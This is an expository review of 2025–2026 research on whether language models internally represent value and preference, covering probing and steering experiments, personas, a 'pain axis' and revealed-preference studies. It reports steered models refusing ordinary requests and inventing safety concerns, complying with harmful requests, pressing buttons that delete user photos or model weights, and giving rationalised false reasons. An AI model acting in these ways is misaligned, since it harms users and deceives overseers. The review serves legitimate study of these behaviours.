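They tested three open models on two tasks. In the first, the model moves through a maze on a 5 by 5 grid towards a goal. It can see only the neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists everything it has already seen. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached the goal in only 12.64% of mazes, and in 81.2% of mazes it moved back and forth between the same squares at least once. The second task is WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. The final score runs from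 0 to 1, depending on how well the product matches.

In the grid, the researchers defined the value of a move by the number of steps to the goal that would remain after it, treating unexplored squares as unblocked. Suppose the goal is three squares above the model and the square directly above it is blocked. Moving left or right would leave four steps, and moving down would leave six. Someone who ignored the obstacle would move up, because that would seem to leave only two.

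In WebShop, the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from there 40 times and averaging the final scores. This measures how well the model itself would do after that click, which may differ from how well an ideal shopper would do.

For both tasks, they trained linear probes on the activations that the model had before it produced any output. Then they compared the best option according to the probe with the one the model chose. The table shows how often only one of them was right:

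| Task | Model | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

This is value-policy dissociation, in which the activations support the right ranking but the action does not follow it. The difference between the two columns is partly due to how accurate the probes were. In the grid, the probes were right in at least about 98% of states, so there were few cases in which only the model could be right.

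On WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B chose the better product 48% of the time when the probe was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 50% and 48% for Qwen2.5-32B, and 52% and 72% for GPT-OSS-20B. If the models had been choosing by the ranking that the probe read, they should have done better when that ranking was correct. One reason they did not may be that the study left out easy choices by including only pages on which the model, when sampled repeatedly, clicked on at least two different products.

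### Whose evaluation the probe reads

These results have two possible explanations. The model may have evaluated its options but not used the evaluation. Or it may have represented only facts about the situation, and the probe may have learned to compute an evaluation from them. The second explanation is possible because such facts can be enough to rank the options even if the model never ranks them.

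The second possibility is serious because the prompt in the grid task states the model's position, the goal and every known obstacle, and the researchers' values depend only on these. Luo and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the map, and these got all 25 squares right in 72% to 80% of states. They trained the value probes on correct answers that the model never received.

The main comparison in the grid was a rule that ranks moves by distance to the goal and ignores obstacles. The probe did much better than this rule where the model had to take a detour, so it was using more than the position and the goal. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can't search for a path itself. Another linear probe could estimate the distance to the goal from every open square, including those that required detours, using a single set of activations. The network must therefore have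 at least partly combined information about the obstacles and the goal.

But on such a small grid, a few simple facts, such as which neighbouring squares are blocked and which direction the goal is in, might be enough to rank most moves. To rule this out, the researchers would need to train a similar probe directly on the information in the prompt, as Bush and colleagues did for the Sokoban board. If that probe ranked moves as well, the activations would have added nothing.

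The comparison method in WebShop ranks products by how many distinctive words they share with the request. It did well, but the probe was more accurate, at around 80%. Simple word matching therefore can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, but the probe could still have combined several descriptive facts, such as price and product type. An evaluation made from such facts could be the model's own only if the model, and not just the probe, combined them.

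The experiments provide some evidence that the models contain information about whether an option suits a particular end. The goal differs between mazes and the request differs between shopping tasks, so a move or product that is good in one case may be bad in another. The probes worked on new mazes and new shopping tasks. However, every maze goal was a square to reach, and the options were single moves or clicks rather than general strategies.

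### From a reading to a choice

Luo and colleagues next tried to make the models act on the ranking. They first steered the activations along the probe's direction, just enough to raise the probe's estimate for the better option. This had little effect on the models' choices. Larger changes along the same direction worked in some layers, but not consistently.

A probe can read a quantity well and still give a poor direction for steering. Suppose a network has two activations, where the first equals the value plus noise and the second equals the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves exactly the value. The smallest change that raises this reading by 1 adds 0.5 to the first activation and subtracts 0.5 from the second. But if later layers use the sum of the two activations, the change cancels out and the network's choice stays the same. When the value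 itself rises by 1, only the first activation changes, so the sum rises by 1.

To find a better direction, the researchers measured how activations naturally change when value changes. In the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was free in the first and blocked in the second. In WebShop, they compared the activations for two products on the same page. For each pair, they recorded the difference in value Δv and the difference in activations Δh, and then looked for the matrix B that best fits

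Δh ≈ BΔv

To steer the models, they multiplied the change in value they wanted by B, a method they call *Natural Value Transport*. In the later layers, it shifted the models' preferences towards the better option more consistently than the probe's direction did. Random directions of the same strength and scrambled versions of B did not reproduce the effect consistently.

They then combined the two tools, using the probe to identify the better option at each decision and the new direction to push the model towards it. In WebShop, the average score of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.358 to 0.452, and the other two models improved by 0.028 and 0.041. In the grid, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 30 of 100 test mazes, up from 14, while the other models reached it in 6 and 9 more mazes than before. Some of the improvement in the grid may have come from a separate safeguard, which replaced moves into known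 obstacles or off the grid with the valid move that the probe rated highest.

This shows that the probe's information is useful and that researchers can use it to influence the model's choices, but not that the model had already formed the right evaluation. The probe was trained on correct answers, so some of the guidance came from outside the model. Natural Value Transport might also work by changing how the model represents the board. Blocking a square adds an obstacle as well as making a move worse, and B may capture both changes. The model might then avoid the move because its activations represent an obstacle there, not because they represent the move as bad.

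The models also had little or no chance to reason before acting. The two Qwen models had no special reasoning mode, and GPT-OSS-20B ran at a low reasoning setting. A model that wrote out a comparison of its options might use the same information better. All three models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

These results are compatible with those for the value axis, because detecting that an approach is going badly is different from choosing a better one. Steering along the value axis changed whether Qwen3-8B persisted, but not which option it picked from the user's list. In the grid, the probe could rank the next moves, but Qwen2.5-7B often kept going back and forth. Building a value axis for that model and reading it during these loops could help explain why. If the reading stayed high, nothing in the network would be signalling that the approach had failed. If it fell and the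 model kept looping, the model would have an estimate of its prospects but would not be using it to change course.

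## Experiments on language models: preferences between options

A reading that falls when an approach is failing may prompt a model to stop, but it doesn't determine what the model should do instead. A model can choose more easily between two approaches or two tasks if it has a rating of each before starting either. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for such ratings inside language models, and some also looked at how training attaches a rating to an option that had none.

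### Measuring what a model prefers

To establish what a model prefers, Gilg and colleagues first showed two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and let them choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The order within each pair was random, so a tendency to pick the first task would not favour any particular task.

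They then gave each task a number μ, its *utility*, choosing the numbers that made the observed choices most likely. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, gives the formula:

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have equal utilities, the model should pick each half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, it should pick A 84% of the time. Like the Elo scores of the maze agents, the utilities only summarise choices.

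To look for something inside the models that corresponds to them, Gilg and colleagues had each model read one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the activations at the end of the request. No second task was present, so the probe could not be reading a comparison. The table shows how well its predictions correlated with the utilities of tasks it had not seen:

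| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| New tasks on a topic left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |

A probe could predict many of Gemma's choices from the topic alone, because Gemma tends to choose mathematics and avoid harmful requests. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, a network that turns text into numbers representing its content. Probes trained on the models' own activations predicted the utilities better, and their advantage was larger on topics left out of training.

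The earlier report also tested the base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant. Across topics, the base model's activations predicted the assistant's preferences with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the assistant itself and 0.35 for a small text encoder. The base model's result is odd because it has no settled preferences of that kind. The report suggests two explanations. The base model may have learned to represent what the character in a text would value. Or it may have only descriptive features that correlate with value, such as a representation of "this leads to food", which later training turns into an evaluation.

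### What "you adore cheese" shows

If the probe captures how the model evaluates a task, and not just what the task is, its score should change when only the model's preferences change. Gilg and colleagues tested this by adding prompts such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and measuring the change in how often the model chose each task and the change in the probe's score. For tasks about the topic in the prompt, the two changes had a correlation of about 0.95 in both models.

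Harder versions of the test made it less likely that this result came from a crude link between a word in the prompt and the same word in the task. In one, the prompt gave the model a love of cheese and a dislike of mathematics, or the reverse, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt did not specify which preference should take priority, but the probe's score still correlated with the model's choices (0.88). In another, the prompt was a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence changed, from a fascination with some subject to a dislike of it. The probe ranked the matching task first among 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

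So the probe's rating of a task changes when the model's preference changes, even if the new preference was never part of its training. This is good evidence that the model evaluates tasks, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them in the way needed to choose strategies. The cheese prompt states what to like, so to rate a cheese task highly, the model only has to match the task to that stated liking. It doesn't have to work out what completing the task would bring about.

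The most striking change came from an "evil" persona, whose prompt describes a man who enjoys cruelty. The researchers took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They supplied a response that fulfilled the request and read the probe at the end of it. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones:

| Probe trained on | Default assistant | Evil persona |
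|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the direction that represents the assistant's favourite tasks as good gave higher scores to harmful tasks. The encoder's ranking did not reverse. Gemma's ranking also did not reverse under a different persona, Aura, who claims to have an inner life, so adding a persona prompt is not enough to produce the reversal.

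But this clean reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the supplied response. At the end of the user's request, and in Qwen at both points, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. In a different test, a prompt that ordered the model to lie also flipped the encoder's ranking of true and false statements. A reversal can therefore come from a representation of the text alone, and the evil persona's results would be weak evidence without the cheese prompts and the biographies.

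### From a rating to a choice

To test whether the rating affects choices, Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma along the probe's direction, which they call the *preference vector*. They showed the model two tasks, added the vector to the activations on one task's tokens, and subtracted it from the activations on the other's. With changes of 6% of the activations' normal size, the model chose a given task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on the sign. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The preference vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

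When the researchers steered only one of two harmless tasks, lowering its rating could make Gemma avoid it completely, but raising its rating made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. They suggest this is because the model already rates most ordinary requests near the top of its scale.

The project's earlier report had found a much weaker effect, a shift of about 17 percentage points on tasks where the model was undecided. That report used a direction from layer 31, where the probe read preferences best. The later work found that steering was most effective around layer 23, so the choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. In the image models that count objects, the best place to read also differed from the best place to intervene.

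None of the methods the researchers tried produced a similar effect on Qwen, although its probe was the more accurate of the two. The strong evidence that the rating drives choices therefore comes from only one model. Gilg and colleagues also found several unrelated directions that predicted preferences about equally well, so they do not claim that this direction is the model's only representation of preference.

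The vector may represent willingness to comply rather than how good a task is, since steering towards the positive end raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. But Gemma's responses to ordinary requests don't fit that explanation. It refused them and invented safety concerns when steered towards the negative end. When steered towards the positive end, it sometimes turned work down as beneath it, and in one case rated its willingness at 12 out of 10.

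The effect also depended on where the researchers added the vector. Some long prompts contained an ethical problem that Gemma would normally point out, such as an executive tipping off a friend about a secret acquisition. Raising the rating of that passage suppressed the warning. In 49% of trials, lowering the rating of a harmless passage in the same position made Gemma report a nonexistent ethical problem, compared with 2% when the researchers steered a neutral passage elsewhere. A general change of mood would not depend on the passage, so the vector seems to mark particular content as good or bad. A system would need to do this to compare strategies listed in a prompt.

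### Whose preferences they are

If the evil persona prefers harmful tasks and the assistant persona prefers harmless ones, it is unclear which preference belongs to the model. To address this, Gilg and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on the assistant persona also works for other personas, including a mathematician and a strategist.

A probe that encoded only the assistant's preferences would predict another persona's choices only as far as the two personas agree. The assistant's utilities and the evil persona's have a correlation of −0.146, so such a probe should do slightly worse than chance. When the actual probe was applied to activations recorded under the evil persona, its predictions had a correlation of +0.243, which is weak but positive. The same pattern held for every pair among the seven personas, whichever persona's probe was used.

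The assistant's vector also steered the other personas. Across six personas, it raised the rate at which a task was chosen from about 5% to about 95% on average. It could make the evil persona pick a helpful task, which counts against the idea that the vector measures obedience to the persona prompt.

These results suggest that the personas share part of a mechanism for rating things but differ in what they rate highly, much as one navigation program can score routes for a driver who hates tolls and for another who hates traffic. On this view, the rating mechanism is part of the model and works with the preferences of whichever character the model is playing.

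Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences belonging to a single hidden agent behind a model's personas. Some people think all personas are roles played by such an agent, in which case a linear probe trained on many personas might be expected to pick up the agent's own preferences, though it could easily miss them.

The sharing has limits. Most of the personas existed only in a prompt, but the researchers also tested a version of Qwen whose weights had been changed to make it a sadist. A probe from the default assistant revealed almost nothing about this version, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that a smaller model such as Gemma may have to represent many characters' preferences in one space, while a larger one can keep them separate.

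The default assistant is also a special case because its preferences appear without any persona prompt. On a sample of 200 tasks, they hardly changed when the researchers added "You are a helpful assistant" (a correlation of 0.975). Training put these preferences into the weights, so calling them the model's own is more reasonable than it would be for the preferences of a character that lasts for one conversation. But another prompt can still replace them.

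### Reward in a maze of office supplies

A model may have learned its ratings of tasks such as writing fiction or solving equations from the associations those tasks have in millions of human texts. To see how reward affects a model's response to something neutral, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, trained models to walk through a maze made of three office emoji. In the main version, stepping on a ruler earned 20 points, stepping on a card index lost 10, and stepping on a receipt lost 0.1. The researchers call these tiles Gold, Mold and Path, but the models saw only the emoji. Other versions swapped the rewarded and punished emoji.

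Each walk lasted 15 steps. A random "wind" sometimes pushed the model off course, so it kept landing on Mold even after learning to avoid it. Visited tiles turned into Mold, which stopped the model from stepping back and forth between two Gold tiles.

After training, the researchers built thousands of walks that differed systematically only in the last tile. They averaged the activations at the final move for each tile and computed two directions:

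v_Gold = Gold average − average of Mold and Path

v_Mold = Mold average − average of Gold and Path

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the network had only learned three equally distinct categories, the averages would form an equilateral triangle and the cosine would be −0.5. At the layers where the Gold and Mold directions were most opposed, their cosine was between −0.95 and −0.84 across ten trained models, compared with −0.23 to −0.13 before training. Training had therefore pushed Gold and Mold towards opposite ends of a scale. The Path average lies between the other two, but not on the straight line joining them.

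The next result is harder to explain by anything specific to the maze. The researchers took the directions from the trained model and added them to the original model, which had never been in the maze. The Mold direction made the original model's replies gloomier, lowered its confidence in its answers and made it refuse more requests. The Gold direction had the opposite effects. Directions computed the same way from the untrained model had no such effects.

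Subtracting Gold, or adding Mold, also produced extreme self-doubt. In one case the model correctly calculated that some dogs need 147 kilograms of food a week. It then rejected the answer, recalculated, got 147 again, and rejected it again.

Han and colleagues conclude that the model already had this axis before the maze training, as a direction representing how well things are going, and that the training attached Gold to one end and Mold to the other. They call it a *functional welfare axis*, where functional welfare means how well the system is meeting its goals, as far as its behaviour shows. They make no claim about feelings. If they are right, training can assign a value to something new by using an evaluation the model already has.

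There is good evidence that the axis existed before maze training, since a direction created by that training would be unlikely to have such orderly effects on a model without it. The effects also appeared in base models, though more weakly. It is less certain that reward is what connects new things to the axis, because training a model to imitate successful walks, with no reward, produced largely the same results. Learning to seek Gold and avoid Mold may be enough, however the model learns to do so.

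The evidence also does not fully support the name. To show that the axis tracks success outside the maze, the researchers asked the model questions, told it truthfully whether each answer was right, and then took the reading. Readings differed between right and wrong answers, even in models that had never been in the maze. But the model had just read "That's right" or "That's wrong", so the axis may register praise and criticism without the network having evaluated anything. Readings also differed between right and wrong answers given with similar confidence, which suggests that the axis does not track confidence alone. The feedback could explain this difference too, because it contains information that the model's confidence did not reflect.

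The researchers tested whether the axis is just positive and negative sentiment. Directions built from sentiment reproduced most of the effects but not the self-doubt in mathematics. When they removed the sentiment part from the Gold direction, the remainder still produced the self-doubt.

### Did the model come to like rulers?

If training had made the model favor Gold in general, its answers about the rewarded emoji should be positive outside the maze too. Han wrote some of the sentiment questions to test this. In an online discussion of the paper, he said that the results were unclear and that he took them as a null result. He did not think the model "likes" the Gold emoji elsewhere, though he had not studied this rigorously. He also did not know whether readings follow the total reward of a walk or only its last tile, which matters because an estimate of value should reflect all the reward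 still to come.

Training a model to pick a certain word seems to have had a broader effect. When Jiang and colleagues put a trained word such as "accordion" into ordinary sentences, its reading on the value axis, which tracks confidence in the current approach, rose about 25 times as much as the readings for control words. The two results aren't directly comparable, since one comes from activations and the other from what the model said. But in the maze, the ruler was good only as a place to step. A model that rated stepping on it highly during the walk but was indifferent to rulers afterwards would have kept the value tied to the task, which is closer to valuing a means than to acquiring a new final end.

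Nobody has shown that this happened. Researchers could test it by telling a maze-trained model that card indexes now earn points and rulers lose them. If the readings for the two objects swapped at the next move, the rating would depend on the model's current goal. If rulers kept their high reading until further training, the model would have a stored preference for stepping on them.

### When a rating begins to affect choice

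A model could also have an axis for good and bad long before that axis influences its choices. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) examined four successive stages of one open model, OLMo-2-32B: the base model, a version trained to imitate good answers, a version trained on preferences between answers, and the finished assistant. *Valence* here means a positive or negative internal state. The researchers gave all four the same transcripts, with and without steering along a valence axis, and measured how strongly the outcome depended on the amount of steering.

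The model began to choose in line with the steered valence during preference training. This happened whether the steering used a direction from the finished assistant or a separate direction from each stage. The directions at the different stages suggested that preference training made use of a valence representation the model already had.

This fits what Han and colleagues found, and it distinguishes two possible effects of training. Training can place something new on an existing scale, as maze training did with the emoji, or it can connect the scale to behaviour. A network whose scale was not connected to its behaviour would show value-policy dissociation.

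### Good, true and the reasons a model gives

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on preferences between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones. An earlier study, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), offers a possible explanation. Lu, Song and Wang asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose 175 statements about values, on questions such as whether abortion should be legal. They found the direction along which the model's activations varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's verdict.

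Steering along this axis also changed how the model classified the mood of news headlines. It shifted the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model judged simple facts, such as whether one letter comes before another, a separate axis for truth gave almost the same readings as this one (a correlation of 0.995). Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents "good" and "true" on the same scale, and they found a similar axis in the other models they tested, eight in all.

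The shared axis makes it harder to probe for evaluations of strategies. The sentence "Route B will arrive too late" may be true and also count against route B, but a probe on this axis might give it a high reading because the model represents the sentence as true. To distinguish truth from a favourable evaluation, researchers would need true statements that count against a strategy as well as true statements in its favour.

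The axis also affected the reasons the model gave. Lu and colleagues had the model reason before answering and steered it towards the wrong answer. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it wrote that *i* comes before *h*. On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". It could defend either answer to that question with accurate facts by choosing which ones to mention.

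If verdicts ordinarily shape reasons in this way, a model's explanation of why it chose a strategy is weak evidence of how it chose. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers steered the activations while the model was writing its reasons and may have biased each step of the argument separately. A better test would fix the model's verdict first, leave the reasoning unsteered, and check whether the reasons still supported that verdict.

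### Emotions and pain

Other researchers have looked for states that resemble feelings. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 171 representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity and desperation, in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers built each representation from short stories about one emotion. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), these representations follow the emotional tone of a conversation and influence the model's output, but Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels anything. The review finds the evidence for "functional emotions" mixed. In animals, emotion reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, but the representations in Claude change its output without doing this.

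Han and colleagues used the same method to compare their maze directions with 171 emotions. After training, Gold pointed towards emotions such as pride and love, and Mold towards shame and humiliation. The emoji had therefore gained a positive or negative emotional tone, but the main direction for emotional tone did not produce the self-doubt in mathematics. This suggests that emotional tone and an estimate of success overlap but are not the same.

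Pain is a useful test case because people usually act to end it. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a direction in each of 25 open models by contrasting sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain with sentences about fear, anger and harmless sensations. Average readings along this direction, in units of the typical spread between conversations, were +0.43 when a user mistreated the model, −0.35 in neutral conversations and −0.60 when the user described their own suffering.

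The researchers then let steered versions of Qwen2.5 choose between buttons. They had first fine-tuned these models to stop denying that they feel pain. With the pain direction active, the models pressed buttons that would delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without it. They did so even when the button offered nothing in return, so they were not accepting harm in exchange for relief, as an animal in pain might. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly disrupts the models' avoidance of harm.

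In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) repeated part of this work. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete the user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, the pain direction made it choose deletion 80% to 83% of the time, compared with 16% to 29% for a sadness direction. However, the pain direction responded most to harm aimed at the model only in some layers. In late layers, it responded more to insults aimed at a coworker or the user than to the same insults aimed at the model.

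The pain direction changed the model's choices dramatically, but this doesn't show that the direction rates options. The researchers added it to everything the model processed, so it could have affected decision-making in general. To test whether a direction rates options, researchers have to add it to just one option and see whether the model's choice moves towards that option, as Gilg and colleagues did.

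Asking the models would not have helped either. Ferrara found that Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 steered trials, although a probe could distinguish the pain from sadness almost perfectly. After Ferrara trained smaller models to report the pain, they did so on every new task, so the information had been available to them but they had not used it in their answers. A model's denial that it prefers one strategy is therefore weak evidence that it has no internal rating of the strategies.

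Williams points out that states like these might represent goals the model is disposed to reach, or beliefs about what is valuable. The difference matters less for judging strategies than for welfare, because a belief that route B serves the end better than route A is already an evaluation of the two routes.

### Two different signals

The value axis in Qwen3-8B and the preference vector in Gemma-3-27B both look like evaluations, but they behave differently:

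| | Value axis | Preference vector |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers built it from | Text before and after a guess meets a hidden rule | Choices between pairs of tasks |
| What it seems to track | Whether the current approach is working | How favourable an option is |
| Effect of steering an option in the prompt | The model picks it no more often | The choice moves between about 1% and 99% |
| Effect of steering the model's own output | It persists or reconsiders | It becomes more or less willing |

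In reinforcement learning theory, the first resembles V(s), the value of the present situation, and the second resembles Q(s, o), the value of taking option o in that situation. The value of a situation doesn't determine whether one option is better than another. If a flood leaves route A with a 5% chance of success and route B with 20%, the robot has good reason to prefer B, even though its prospects are bad either way. When both routes succeed 99% of the time, its prospects are excellent and it has no reason to prefer either.

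The functional welfare axis is closer to the value axis, since it affects self-doubt and confidence. But Han and colleagues added it to everything the model wrote, so their results don't show whether it would also favour one option over another. The contrast in the table has a similar weakness, because both the models and the options differed. Qwen3-8B picked single words from a list, while Gemma picked tasks it then had to carry out. Researchers could settle this by building both directions in Gemma and adding each one, at the same strength, to the same option.

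### Changing the end and keeping the strategies

The strictest test of whether a model judges strategies by the end they serve keeps the strategies fixed and changes only the end. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) discusses an account in which a goal's meaning is an ordering of policies from better to worse, which a value function specifies. On this account, two descriptions of a goal mean the same thing if they produce the same ordering. A model that understood a new goal in this sense would change its ratings of the same policies to match the new ordering.

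The cheese prompts kept the tasks fixed and changed what the model liked, while the personas changed many preferences at once. The maze experiment gave each model one fixed set of rewards. The maze and shopping experiments on value-policy dissociation varied the goal, but their options were single moves and clicks.

A direct test could have the model choose between two tutoring strategies, showing a student the full solution or giving her a hint. In one prompt, the end would be for her to hand in tonight's homework on time, and in another, to pass an exam next month without help. Neither prompt would include a preference for hints or solutions, so the model could not rank the strategies by matching one to a stated preference.

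Researchers would fit utilities to the model's choices under several such ends, train a probe on some of those ends and test it on the rest. They would also need ends for which the obvious cues suggest the wrong strategy. For example, if the exam is tomorrow, repeats the homework word for word and allows notes, giving the full solution is probably better than giving hints. A model or probe that had learned to connect "exam" with hints would rank the two strategies wrongly.

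If the ratings passed, the last step would be to copy each strategy's rating from the homework prompt into the exam prompt without changing the stated end. A model that chooses by these ratings should then show the student the full solution, even though the prompt still asks it to prepare her for the exam.

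## What observed choices show about preferences and goals

Copying a rating from one prompt into another requires access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the leading commercial models rarely give outsiders. Most research on what those models prefer therefore relies on what they choose, write and do. This evidence covers much larger models than the probing experiments, but very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

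### From choices to scores

Suppose a researcher repeatedly gives a model two ways to help a student with her homework and asks which it would rather use. The model picks a hint over a worked example of a similar problem 69% of the time, and the worked example over the full solution 84% of the time.

To summarise such choices, researchers often use a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each option x gets a utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the utility fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The chance of choosing x over y is then

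P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

If every variance is 0.5, the square root is 1 and this becomes the formula that Gilg and colleagues used. Scores of 1.5 for the hint, 1 for the worked example and 0 for the solution then fit both results:

| Pair | Gap in score | Predicted share for the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Hint, worked example | 0.5 | 69% |
| Worked example, solution | 1.0 | 84% |
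| Hint, solution | 1.5 | 93% |

The first two pairs determine the scores, so the third pair can be used to test them. If the model picks the hint over the solution about 93% of the time, a single scale describes all its choices. If it usually picks the solution, its preferences are circular and no set of scores fits them.

Because only the gaps matter, the scores can't show whether the model rates all three methods as good or all three as poor.

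The percentages may also hide the effect of option order, since language models often favour an option because of its position in the prompt. If this model picks the hint 99% of the time when it comes first and 39% of the time when it comes second, the average is again 69%. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes showing both orders as standard practice and notes that order affects people's moral judgements too. Averaging the two orders cancels a preference for one position, but the average doesn't show how much position mattered.

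Several mechanisms could produce the percentages in the table, and even perfectly consistent choices wouldn't show which one did. The model might estimate how much each method would help the student. It might have a trained tendency to give hints, without making any such estimate, or it might predict what a typical teacher would say. Correctly predicting its choices for new pairs doesn't identify the mechanism either, because a trained tendency toward each option would extend to new pairs just as an estimate would.

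### Coherent choices in large models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set the pattern for applying this method to language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose which of two outcomes they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B".

The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled trios of outcomes produced circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised an answer to each one. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the activations of open models, an approach that Gilg and colleagues later extended with their preference vector.

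In one test of how models value means and ends, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a model that values the starting states only for what they lead to should rate them 0.7 and 0.2. The utilities of larger models came closer to this pattern, and the fit disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

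This is some evidence that the models rate means by their likely results. But a model could pass by learning that a certain state is usually a good sign, without working out what it leads to. The test also didn't change the model's end while keeping the starting states fixed.

The researchers then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows some agreement between the two ways of asking, although the open-ended questions still tested what the models said they would do rather than what they did.

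One result drew particular criticism. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives with the formula

U(N) = a ln N + b

and compared the curves. They concluded that GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Critics replied that the model had only said which state of the world it would prefer, and might have understood this as asking which piece of news was more welcome. One critic reran some of the comparisons with prompts which stated that the people who were not saved would die. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions.

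One of the researchers answered that the new prompts described different outcomes, so the utilities should differ somewhat. He also said that the exchange rates came much closer to one to one when models reasoned first, and he agreed that the models have no single utility function. The order of the preferences may be more robust than their size. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about a later experiment, newer models also rated people from sub-Saharan African countries as much more valuable than people from Western Europe.

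### Choices also depend on beliefs

A robot that takes route A may be in a hurry, or it may wrongly believe that route B is closed, and its choice alone doesn't show which. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to separate preferences from beliefs by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision. They then look for the utilities that best explain the decisions.

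For example, suppose a robot can check whether the lift works before setting out. Checking costs 1 minute and always prevents a wasted trip, which costs k minutes. If p is the robot's stated probability that the lift is broken, checking is worthwhile when

p × k > 1

If the robot checks whenever p is above 0.2, it acts as if a wasted trip lost it 5 minutes. This figure describes how it trades off the strategies more precisely than a list of its preferences would. But a robot that had only learned the rule "check above 20%" would produce the same data without any internal estimate of that loss.

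### When a preferred outcome is at stake

A system can prefer an outcome without doing anything to bring it about, but one that has the outcome as a goal should take steps that make it more likely. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for such steps in five leading models.

Each model chose between every pair of 72 entities that a user might donate to, and separately ranked 36 of them in a single list. The two orders correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so the preferences were very consistent. As a check, the models also ranked the entities alphabetically. They did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to their preferences.

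In separate conversations, the models then advised a user which of two entities to support. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences, but their advice followed those preferences closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to give advice when they preferred the entities less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

However, a model could easily give matching answers to "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" without having any goal of helping the entities it prefers, because the two questions are nearly the same. The advice on pairs even matched the choices between pairs more closely than the models' own ranked lists did, although the lists covered only half the entities.

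Whether preferences affect performance is a harder test. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity would benefit, but the difference was under 1 percentage point. One of them scored 88.9% for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred. A third model showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no significant relationship.

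Slama and colleagues also tested the models on longer tasks in which they could use tools, including computer-security challenges, and found no evidence that preferences affected performance. But the test was small, so they would very probably have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. For each model, they compared its five favourite entities with its five least favourite, running each task five times per entity. That gave 53 × 5 × 5 = 1,325 attempts per group on one set of tasks and 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 on the other.

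The researchers had also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. To treat a correct answer as a means, a model has to connect the answer to the prize, the prize to the donation, and the donation to the entity it prefers. A model with no chance to think this through may not make these connections.

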